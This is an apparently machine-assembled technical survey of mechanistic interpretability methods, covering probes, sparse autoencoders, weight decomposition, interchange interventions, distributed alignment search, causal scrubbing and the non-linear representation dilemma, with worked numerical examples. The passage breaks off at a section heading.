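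The arrangement therefore works well for features that are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, two or more will be active together on only about three inputs in 10,000. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found the same triangle in small networks trained to represent more features than they had dimensions.

### What a probe can show

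A researcher who has a property in mind can search for its direction with a linear probe. She collects activations, labels each one by whether the text was, say, French, and fits the weights that best predict the label. Probes take little compute to train, and the researcher knows what each one is supposed to detect because she chose it.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things people may mean when they say that an internal state represents something. The state may carry information about it, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and later stages may actually use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the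 brain has to process them further before it can easily identify the object. A rat searching a maze for food may have an easily readable record of the texture of the walls that makes no difference to its search. A successful linear probe shows that the information is present in a simple format, but showing that the network uses it takes a different experiment.

A probe can score highly even on an untrained network. In a study of chess-playing networks by Karvonen and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, probes for castling rights scored 0.89 out of 1 on a network with random weights. Castling rights depend partly on how far the game has gone, and the probe could use the list of moves to detect that.

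A low probe score is also inconclusive. If a network stores two rare features in one number, with one feature pushing it up and the other pushing it down, a linear probe cannot account for more than half of the variation in either feature. A readout that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly. Probes also test only for properties that someone has already thought to look for.

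### Letting an autoencoder propose the units

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties, because it learns its own large dictionary of directions from the activations. In the standard design, it rewrites an activation h in two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The second multiplies each entry's direction, a column of D, by that strength and adds up the results to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Researchers call the entries latents, which leaves open whether they are features of the original network. Training adjusts U, D and the biases b and c to minimize

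‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalizes lost information. With this term alone, every activation could use a large share of the dictionary, and the latents would be no easier to interpret than neurons. The other term penalizes latent activity, which favours descriptions that use few latents. A higher λ strengthens this penalty, so fewer latents are active and the reconstruction is less accurate. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

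The penalty on latent strengths makes the autoencoder underestimate them, because a slightly smaller z reduces the penalty. It can also make latents stop responding to any input, and up to 90% of a very large dictionary can go dead this way. Many designs therefore add a loss term that revives dead latents, and some replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as keeping only the 32 strongest latents for each activation.

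Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one of 34 million, about 12 million of them live, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. There are too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels from the texts that activate each latent.

### Dictionaries of different sizes disagree

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) specified that such features would have to be unique, complete (with none missing) and atomic (with no smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

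To test completeness, researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had a similar latent. Others improved it because they captured something the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had no similar latent.

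Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents to see whether they were combinations of simpler ones. It rewrote each direction using about four parts on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

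The three spokes show why such combinations arise. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). A dictionary with only the three original directions needs two latents at strength 2 to reconstruct it, for a penalty of 4λ. A larger dictionary could include a direction halfway between the first two, (0.5, 0.87), and reconstruct the activation with one latent at strength 2, for a penalty of 2λ. If the pair occurs often, training will favour the extra latent, even though the activations contain only three features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn those six features, while a large one might learn nine combinations such as "blue square".

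The sparsity penalty can also leave gaps in a latent's coverage. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 that was active on words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Someone who studied only the texts that activated the first latent would reasonably label it "the word starts with S" and not notice the gap. A map that used this label would then be wrong for "short".

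Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. Their evidence that its units are not atomic is weaker than their evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The parts account for only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that the test was done on those directions without intervening on the network. So GPT-2 could still have a separate Einstein feature that lies close to its features for science and Germany.

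Dictionaries of the same size can match much more closely. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that the latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful signal. The others have weak effects individually, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoder may be recovering the same information each time and dividing it up differently.

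### Random networks and random directions

A dictionary could also score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders for trained Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with autoencoders for the same models with randomized weights.

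For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. Using only that description, the language model then judged whether marked words in other texts activated the latent. In many settings, it did about as well for the randomized networks as for the trained ones. The language model scored close to chance in a control that gave the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each word. So a latent can have an accurate description without reflecting anything the network learned.

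In randomized networks, the latents tended to respond to one word or a few, even in deeper layers, whereas deeper latents in trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may simply preserve structure already present in the text, in which case the autoencoder would be describing that structure correctly. They argue that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a feature is.

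Networks trained on chess give a clearer contrast, because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues used dictionary latents to work out where the pieces were. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 on this test for a trained network, compared with 0.01 for a random one. Ordinary probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had captured information the network had learned about the board but missed some of it.

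In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions kept their random starting values while training adjusted everything else. These and similar restricted autoencoders averaged 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts inside the network. The researchers also used artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in this data but recovered only three of the directions.

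These results discredit particular scores more than they do autoencoders. Some parameters in the restricted versions were still trained, and at two other layers the editing test could not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. When Makelov and colleagues measured how well a few changes to latents could control GPT-2's behaviour on one grammatical task, random directions did much worse than trained ones. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a latent is a unit of the network, and control over a specific behaviour is stronger evidence.

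### Whether the features are useful

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. It had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and probes that used a few autoencoder latents did worse than ordinary linear probes, especially on prompts unlike the training examples. Two other studies from 2025 had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and latents did worse on average than a standard statistical method in every condition. Wu and colleagues found that latents were not competitive with simpler methods for detecting concepts or steering a model towards them.

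One reply is that these tests favour probes, because someone has already named the concept and labeled examples of it. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, and a researcher can then train probes for them. Another reply is that a latent can be a poor detector and still correspond to something the network uses. Shi and colleagues likewise separate performance in applications from the question of whether a latent is a feature. Both replies seem right, but they limit the autoencoder to finding candidates that other methods have to check, which is a smaller role than its early supporters had in mind.

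### Decomposing the weights

Probes and autoencoders describe what a network represents at one point in its calculation, but not how it gets from one layer to the next. Weight decomposition looks for units in the weights instead. It splits the weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components needed for any one input.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where each output is three times one input plus the other:

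y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

The same layer is the sum of two simpler ones. One adds twice the sum of the inputs to each output. The other adds the difference x₁ − x₂ to y₁ and subtracts it from y₂. If the inputs are equal, this difference is zero, so the second component can be deleted without changing the outputs. The layer can also be split in other ways, such as one component for each output, but with equal inputs that split needs both components. A method designed to keep few components active would therefore select the split into sum and difference.

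The largest demonstration that Shi and colleagues describe is a 2026 study by Bushnaq and colleagues of a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split 28 million of the weights into 38,912 components like the two above, each of which reads one combination of inputs and writes to one pattern of outputs. The method estimates how much each component matters for each input. During training, it also searches for harmful combinations of deletions among the components marked unimportant. This helps prevent a component from being marked unimportant just because another compensates for its loss.

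This approach seems to make the results depend less on dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many components available, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the same comparison, the number of live latents in transcoders (similar to sparse autoencoders, but built to approximate a layer's computation) rose with dictionary size.

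A stable number of components does not show that they are the right ones. After training, a longer search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that drastically changed the output when deleted. Shi and colleagues also note that no outside group has audited the results, and that the model is far smaller than the models that have public dictionaries.

### Grading claims about a feature

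Much of the dispute over these units arises because people treat evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims one could make about a feature.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Representation | The feature is statistically encoded: some way of reading the activation predicts it better than a guess made without the activation. |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of reader, such as a linear probe, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy. |
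| Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction. |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation. |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the route that the researcher claims. |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it. |

A successful probe supports the first two claims. Sparse autoencoders are meant for identification, but their usual scores don't establish it, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data. A later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve the network's behaviour without dividing the activation into the network's own features.

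The Donkey Kong transistor shows why the last two claims need their qualifications. Disabling it stops the game, but not because it does anything specific to Donkey Kong, and its name would be little help in predicting what disabling it does to a fourth game. Mechanistic faithfulness is close to the commuting criterion, since both compare the predicted and actual results of interventions. The survey adds the condition that the predictions must cover cases beyond those used to build the account.

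### The unit as a hypothesis

Researchers usually pick a kind of unit before they begin, often because their method produces that kind. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that this choice is a hypothesis that needs testing. They propose checking the levels next to the one where a result appeared. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to faces should check whether the rest of the population can perform the same function without it. If the result is a pattern across a whole population, the researcher should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

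Neuroscientists could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex which task an animal was doing after they excluded every neuron that was selective for the task. The selective neurons had looked like the natural units to describe, but the other neurons also carried the information. Hu and colleagues cite studies of neural networks in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same as a model trained or grew in size, while the particular components that carried it out changed. A description of the algorithm would still hold in such cases, even though a description of those components would soon be out of date.

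Their proposal does not ask for an exhaustive search, or say which neighbouring level to try first or when to stop. It also assumes that researchers can think of the right alternative. Jonas and Kording observed that testing a proposed structure for the chip would be fairly easy, and that the hard part is guessing it. Someone who knew how binary numbers work could look for an adder in the chip, but it is often unclear what to look for in a language model.

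For days of the week, the choice of unit is still open. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days around a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction can capture it. A sparse autoencoder, which represents features as single directions, would tend to split the circle into several latents. When they replaced a model's position on the circle with the position from another prompt, its answers to questions about days changed accordingly, which gives the two-dimensional unit some causal support. But Prieto and colleagues have shown that a network can produce a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. If the circle arises this way in language models, the units are single directions.

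## Testing a proposed match by swapping internal states

The swap that Engels and colleagues made on the circle of weekdays is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace one of its internal states with the same state from a run on another input, the source. If the state stores what they think it stores, the high-level description should predict the network's output after the swap.

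The commuting criterion requires matching interventions at both levels, and swapping internal states is an easy way to get them. The researcher makes the same swap in the high-level model, so nobody has to work out beforehand which activations correspond to which value.

### Three numbers and a hidden sum

Suppose a network takes in three numbers, x, y and z, and always returns their sum. It might add x and y first, or y and z, and its outputs alone cannot settle which. Stanford AI Lab uses a network like this to introduce the method. The test goes as follows:

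1. Write the high-level model. Here it has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and returns S + z.
2. Propose where each variable sits, for example that a certain hidden neuron stores S.
3. Choose pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source.
4. Run the network on the source and record the neuron's value. Then run it on the base with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
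6. Repeat this for many pairs and calculate the share that match, which is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 9). Without a swap, the network returns 6 for the base. If the neuron stores x + y, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9 while z stays at 3, so the output should be 12. If the neuron stores y + z, the swap brings in 5 + 9 = 14 while x stays at 1, so the output should be 15.

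With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both hypotheses predict 12, so this pair of inputs cannot distinguish between them. This happens whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source.

| What the swapped state stores | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 |
| z | 12 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 15 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

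If the first swap in the table gives 12, the neuron might store x + y or just z. The second swap, which uses the second source, distinguishes between these two possibilities.

Input pairs for language models must be chosen just as carefully. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that a model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the right choice and then looking up its letter. Suppose the choices in the base question are labeled A to D and the fourth is right, while those in the source question are labeled J to M and the second is right. Swapping in a source state should make the model answer B, the base's second letter, if the state stores the position, and K if it stores the letter. If both questions used A to D, the model should answer B in either case, so the swap wouldn't show which one the state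 stores.

### What 83 matches in 100 means

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

IIA = (1/n) Σ [ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ]

where n is the number of pairs, N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and H(b, s) is the high-level model's prediction. The bracket counts as 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ.

Suppose 83 of 100 swaps in the adding network produce the predicted sum. Nearly every swap should change the sum, and the sum can take many values, so a neuron with no role would score close to zero. A score of 83 would therefore be strong evidence that the tested neuron carries most of the variable, although the 17 misses would still need explaining.

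The same score can also be weak evidence. If the high-level model predicts no change for 75 of the 100 pairs, a neuron with no role scores 75 because swapping it does nothing. Assuming those 75 pairs all match, a score of 83 means the hypothesis was right about only eight of the 25 pairs that could test it. With 100 pairs, sampling error could also easily move the score by seven points in either direction.

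The network's accuracy roughly limits how well it can match a high-level model that always gives the right answer. A network that is often wrong will seldom match such a model, even if it carries out the same procedure imperfectly. Mueller and colleagues therefore keep only the inputs that the network gets right.

A perfect score does not quite establish causal abstraction, because IIA compares only outputs. In an Alignment Forum post comparing several such tests, Erik and his collaborators point out that a high-level model can pass even if it contains circuits that the network lacks, as long as those circuits never affect the output.

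### Learning where a variable lies

The adding example assumed that one neuron stores the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for variables that are spread over many neurons.

They start with the two neurons that hold binary inputs rotated by 20 degrees, in a network that returns "true" only when both inputs are 1:

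h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the base (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stored the first input, replacing its base value with its source value would have the same effect as changing the base to (1, 1), and the output would become "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is 1.54, so the output stays "false".

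If we rotate both activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), and rotating that forward by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates add up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as the high-level model predicts. The high-level description was right, and only the proposed location was wrong.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large network in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy. For each pair, the method computes a new activation from the base activation h_b and the source activation h_s:

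h′ = R⁻¹( keep(R h_b) + copy(R h_s) )

Here R is the rotation, "copy" keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and "keep" does the reverse. The network then continues from h′. Training adjusts R to minimize

Loss(R) = − Σ log p(H(b, s))

where p(H(b, s)) is the probability that the network, after the swap, gives to the output the high-level model predicts. The loss falls as the network's outputs come to agree with the predictions. Nothing changes except R, since the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Earlier methods had to try one group of neurons after another.

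Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. The natural high-level model has one variable for whether the objects in the first pair are equal and another for the second pair. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS located both variables with an IIA of 100%. Searching groups of neurons gave a best score of 60%, compared with about 50% for chance. An alternative model, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%.

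Another experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "sitars" versus "instruments". DAS again reached 100%, for a model with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But Geiger and colleagues could split the supposed entailment variable almost perfectly into a part for each word. BERT had stored the two words together, and the relation could be worked out from them later. The same attempt failed on the small network, which does seem to store whether a pair is equal. All these scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they do not measure how well the results carry over to new inputs.

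### Alpaca and the price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. They report that nobody had previously used causal abstraction on a large general-purpose language model. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 entries, and trying every possible k would have taken too long, so their version of DAS also learns k.

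The task was to say "yes" if a price fell within a stated range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models, all of which always give the right answer:

| What the high-level model computes on the way | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% |
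| The midpoint of the range | 70% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% |

To see how a swap distinguishes them, suppose the base input has a price of $3 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source input has a price of $7 and a range of $5 to $9. Both prices are above their lower bounds, so swapping the variable that records this should leave the answer at "yes". Swapping in the source's midpoint, $7, should change the answer to "no", because the base's price is $4 from that midpoint and the base's range extends only $2 on either side of its own midpoint.

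At one location, the model with two bounds scored 83%. With a random rotation instead of the learned one, the score fell to 53%. If we treat 53% as the floor and Alpaca's task accuracy of 85% as the ceiling, the learned rotation covered 30 of the 32 points between them. For the two weaker models, a random rotation scored about 60%, so their scores of 70% and 72% are only about 10 and 12 points better than random.

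The learned rotations also worked on new inputs. One trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% on $2.51 to $5.51, and another scored almost as well when the instructions asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds, at least for ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. Wu and colleagues excluded narrower and wider ranges because Alpaca made too many mistakes on them.

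### A benchmark for finding variables

MIB made it easier to compare methods by fixing the models, tasks and input pairs. Mueller and colleagues tested DAS against several other ways of choosing what to swap. The table gives some of their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, at whichever layer scored best.

| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder latents | DAS |
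|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 68% | 73% | 65% | 91% |
| Language spoken in a city | 57% | 64% | 57% | 70% |
| Carried digit in a two-digit addition | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that uses the high-level model to build its units. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than neurons, consistent with disappointing results in 2025 on their usefulness. The language scores need to be compared with a high baseline, because half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

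Every method did poorly on the carried digit. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping the carry should remove the carried 1 and change the answer from 42 to 32. On Gemma 2, a smaller model, all the methods scored at chance, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success on Llama. A failed search cannot show whether the models have no such variable or store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

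*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants located variables substantially better by using more flexible methods with non-linear steps. However, a match is weaker evidence when it comes from a more flexible map.

### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions are a type of activation patching. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, connects activation patching to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues that traced gender bias through the layers of a language model. A researcher using activation patching usually replaces part of the network's state and measures how much the output changes, which doesn't require a high-level model.

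For example, most language models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find the parts responsible, a researcher can patch in states from a sentence with the names reversed, one part at a time, and see which patches make "John" more likely. This shows which parts matter but not what they compute. In the adding network, a researcher without a hypothesis who saw a patch change the output from 6 to 12 would learn little more than that the neuron matters.

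Patching parts separately can also miss how they work together. If two parts can each do the same job alone, replacing one may have no effect. Mueller and colleagues note that the effects of single patches may not predict the effect of several at once. Some researchers use zeros, averages or noise as replacements, and these values can disrupt a network simply because they are unusual.

Causal scrubbing, developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making only those swaps of internal states that should not change the output if the hypothesis is correct. It then checks whether the output stays the same.

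Suppose we hypothesize that one state in the adding network stores x + y and another stores z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), we can replace the first state with its value from any input where x + y = 3, such as (2, 1, 9), and the second with its value from any input where z = 3, such as (7, 8, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output will still be 6. If the first state instead stores y + z and the second stores x, the output will be 10 + 7 = 17.

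| Method | What it swaps | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Any part of the state, often one at a time | Output before and after | What the part stores, and parts that back each other up |
| Interchange intervention | The state that supposedly stores a variable | Output and the high-level model's prediction | False claims about steps that do not affect the output |
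| Causal scrubbing | Everything the hypothesis treats as interchangeable | Average output before and after | Errors that cancel out, and hypotheses that allow no swaps |

The last entry in the table is a serious loophole. Erik and his collaborators describe an "explanation" in which every part of the network stores all the information it receives and all of it matters. Causal scrubbing then allows no swaps, so the explanation always passes even though it explains nothing. Comparing averages is also lenient, since outputs of 5 and 7 would count as agreeing with an original output of 6.

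However, causal scrubbing can be stricter than interchange interventions. It treats each route from input to output as if it had its own copy of the network's parts, so it can mix states from more inputs at once. The computation this requires can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Interchange interventions detect more errors if they swap several states together. In another example from the post, a network computes its answer several times and takes a majority vote. Changing one copy never changes the result, so single swaps cannot show that an account of what that copy does is false.

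### States that no input produces

Swapping in a state from a real input can create a combination of values that no real input produces. In the network with two rotated neurons, the failed swap left them at 0.60 and 0.94, a pair that none of the four possible inputs produces. After the rotation, the swap produced 0.60 and 1.28, the same values that the input (1, 1) produces.

The problem can also grow as the calculation continues. If a later part of the network combines two states from different inputs, it may end up in a state that no single input could produce. The researcher is then testing how the network behaves under conditions that never occur when it runs normally.

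An output that no hypothesis predicts is one sign of trouble. If the adding network returns 47 after a swap, the swap has probably disrupted it. A high score does not rule out a problem, though, because a search such as DAS may find a direction that works only by putting the network into an unusual state. The states after a swap are therefore worth comparing with those from ordinary inputs.

### Inputs that are too narrow or too easy

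Suppose every input to the adding network had z equal to x + 2, as in (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Between any two inputs, x and z would change by the same amount, so x + y and y + z would make the same predictions for every swap and get the same score, possibly a perfect one. Nearly identical scores for several rival descriptions suggest that the inputs do not distinguish between them.

A learned rotation can also fit coincidences in its training pairs. Wu and colleagues ran their method on a model with Alpaca's underlying architecture but random weights, which could not do the price task. The scores still reached 69%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer (66%), but fell to 0% on new price ranges and instructions. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise its score on small random networks, except when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Good results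 on training pairs followed by a collapse on new ones suggest that the search has found a coincidence.

Easy inputs can make the wrong high-level model look right even before researchers swap any internal states. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The textbook procedure is to convert both lengths to one unit and compare them. For one four-billion-parameter model, the true difference in length explained 69% of the variation in its preferences across all examples, but only 2% when the lengths were close. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% in the close cases. When Sasaki and colleagues intervened on directions for these cues, the answers shifted as expected. The cues and the textbook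 procedure mostly agree on easy questions, so a test limited to those questions would not have shown that the model differed from the procedure.

### When a partial score hides a wrong description

A description that scores 78% can be wrong in a specific way, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", with each of A, B and C true half the time. Using DAS, they found a location in a middle layer where the hypothesis "this stores the final answer" had an IIA of about 78%.

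A state that stores only C would score nearly as well. When C is true in the source, which happens half the time, the actual and predicted outputs are both true. When C is false in the source, the actual output depends on whether A and B are both true in the base, but the predicted output depends on whether they are both true in the source. These agree in 10 cases out of 16, so the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10/16, or about 81%. A state with no role would score about 53%, so 78% is well above the baseline even though the hypothesis names the wrong variable.

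Li and colleagues found this by checking which inputs' states could be swapped successfully. One large group consisted mainly of inputs where A and B were not both true. For these inputs the final answer is C, so the two descriptions agree. The researchers then added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable and found it elsewhere in the network with a nearly perfect score.

Li and colleagues used the same approach on Gemma 2, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, but poorly for those in between. Keeping only the inputs that asked about those four positions raised the score to 90%. Choosing inputs on which the hypothesis already works almost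 guarantees a higher score, so they also trained classifiers to predict which new inputs it would fit. One classifier, which used sparse autoencoder latents, picked out inputs on which the score was 98%.

A high score within a group can still be weak evidence for a match. In Llama 3.1, a version of DAS that tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from the city's other attributes scored only 14.3% on new examples. Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with scores of around 98%. But swapping the language between two Spanish-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace that plays no role in the answer would also pass that test.

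## Why several high-level accounts can pass the same test

Rival accounts of a network can all pass the same test. Philosophers described an extreme version of this problem long before anyone tested such accounts by swapping a network's internal states. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Soon afterwards, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

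### A stone that runs a traffic light

Suppose a stone warms in the sun, and we record its temperature once a minute. Afterwards, we label the readings with the states of a traffic-light program that goes from red to green to amber and back to red.

| Minute | Temperature | Traffic light | Another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | red | start |
| 1 | 10.1° | green | work |
| 2 | 10.2° | amber | stop |
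| 3 | 10.3° | red | stop |
| 4 | 10.4° | green | stop |
| 5 | 10.5° | amber | stop |

If "red" means 10.0° or 10.3°, and so on down the column, the stone went through the traffic light's states in the right order. With the labels in the last column, the same stone runs a different program. We could match it to any program of this kind, because no temperature occurs twice and we can give each one whatever label we need.

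David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules in other circumstances. A traffic light at red always turns green next. The stone went from 10.0° (red) to 10.1° (green) only because the sun kept shining. If a cloud had then cooled it back to 10.0°, it would have gone from green to red. The commuting criterion includes Chalmers's condition, since it requires the two routes to agree under interventions too.

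Chalmers saw that his reply did not rule out every such labeling. Suppose we attach a clock to the stone that keeps ticking whatever the weather. Its readings never repeat, so we can label them as freely as we labeled the temperatures, but now red would lead to green on cloudy days too. Adding a dial that stays where it is set extends this to programs that can start in several states. Adding a record of all past inputs extends it to programs with inputs, as long as the device's outputs are right.

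He therefore added the requirement that each variable in a program's state have its own physical part. Real programs usually have several such variables. Constructive abstraction similarly requires a separate cluster of neurons for each variable. Interpretability researchers relaxed this requirement by allowing a change of coordinates before clustering, and how much it still rules out depends on how complicated a change is allowed.

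### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it rules out almost nothing if the change of coordinates can be any invertible function. In that case, a network that solves a task passes the interchange test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
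- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

To see how the argument works, take the network that adds three numbers, and suppose it really adds x and y first. We can pass it off as a network that adds y and z first:

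1. Pick a layer. Since it has lost no information, its activation determines x, y and z, and therefore y + z.
2. Build a map that puts y + z in one coordinate and a full record of the input in the others.
3. Swap the first coordinate. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, the result combines a y + z of 14 with a record of (1, 2, 3). No input produces this combination, so we can still choose which activation it stands for.
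4. Choose an activation from which the network returns 15, as the false account predicts.
5. Do the same for every other combination, and for any other layer that needs a variable.

The network only needs to have some activation from which it outputs 15. The map computes that the answer should be 15, much as the computation in the stone example was in our labels rather than in the stone. A layer that loses no information also serves as Chalmers's record of past inputs.

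The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that flexible maps can also match algorithms to networks that don't solve it. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the rotations that distributed alignment search uses, and small invertible networks of adjustable size. One test used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model had one variable, which represented the order of the names.

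Of the four Pythia language models tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, and those with 31 and 70 million did not. The invertible networks matched the high-level model to all four. They even reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained models with random weights.

These maps passed on test sentences they had not seen in training, but scored low when the sentences also used new names. The maps had apparently learned to handle particular names instead of finding a variable for the names' order. Training can also fail to produce a suitable map. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, the most flexible maps scored above 80% on random networks, but no map got much above 50% for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their invertible network was too small.

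The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which maps to allow between a network's internal states and the variables in a high-level account. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow any map, a match is meaningless. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so a rotation may also learn part of the task itself.

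### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

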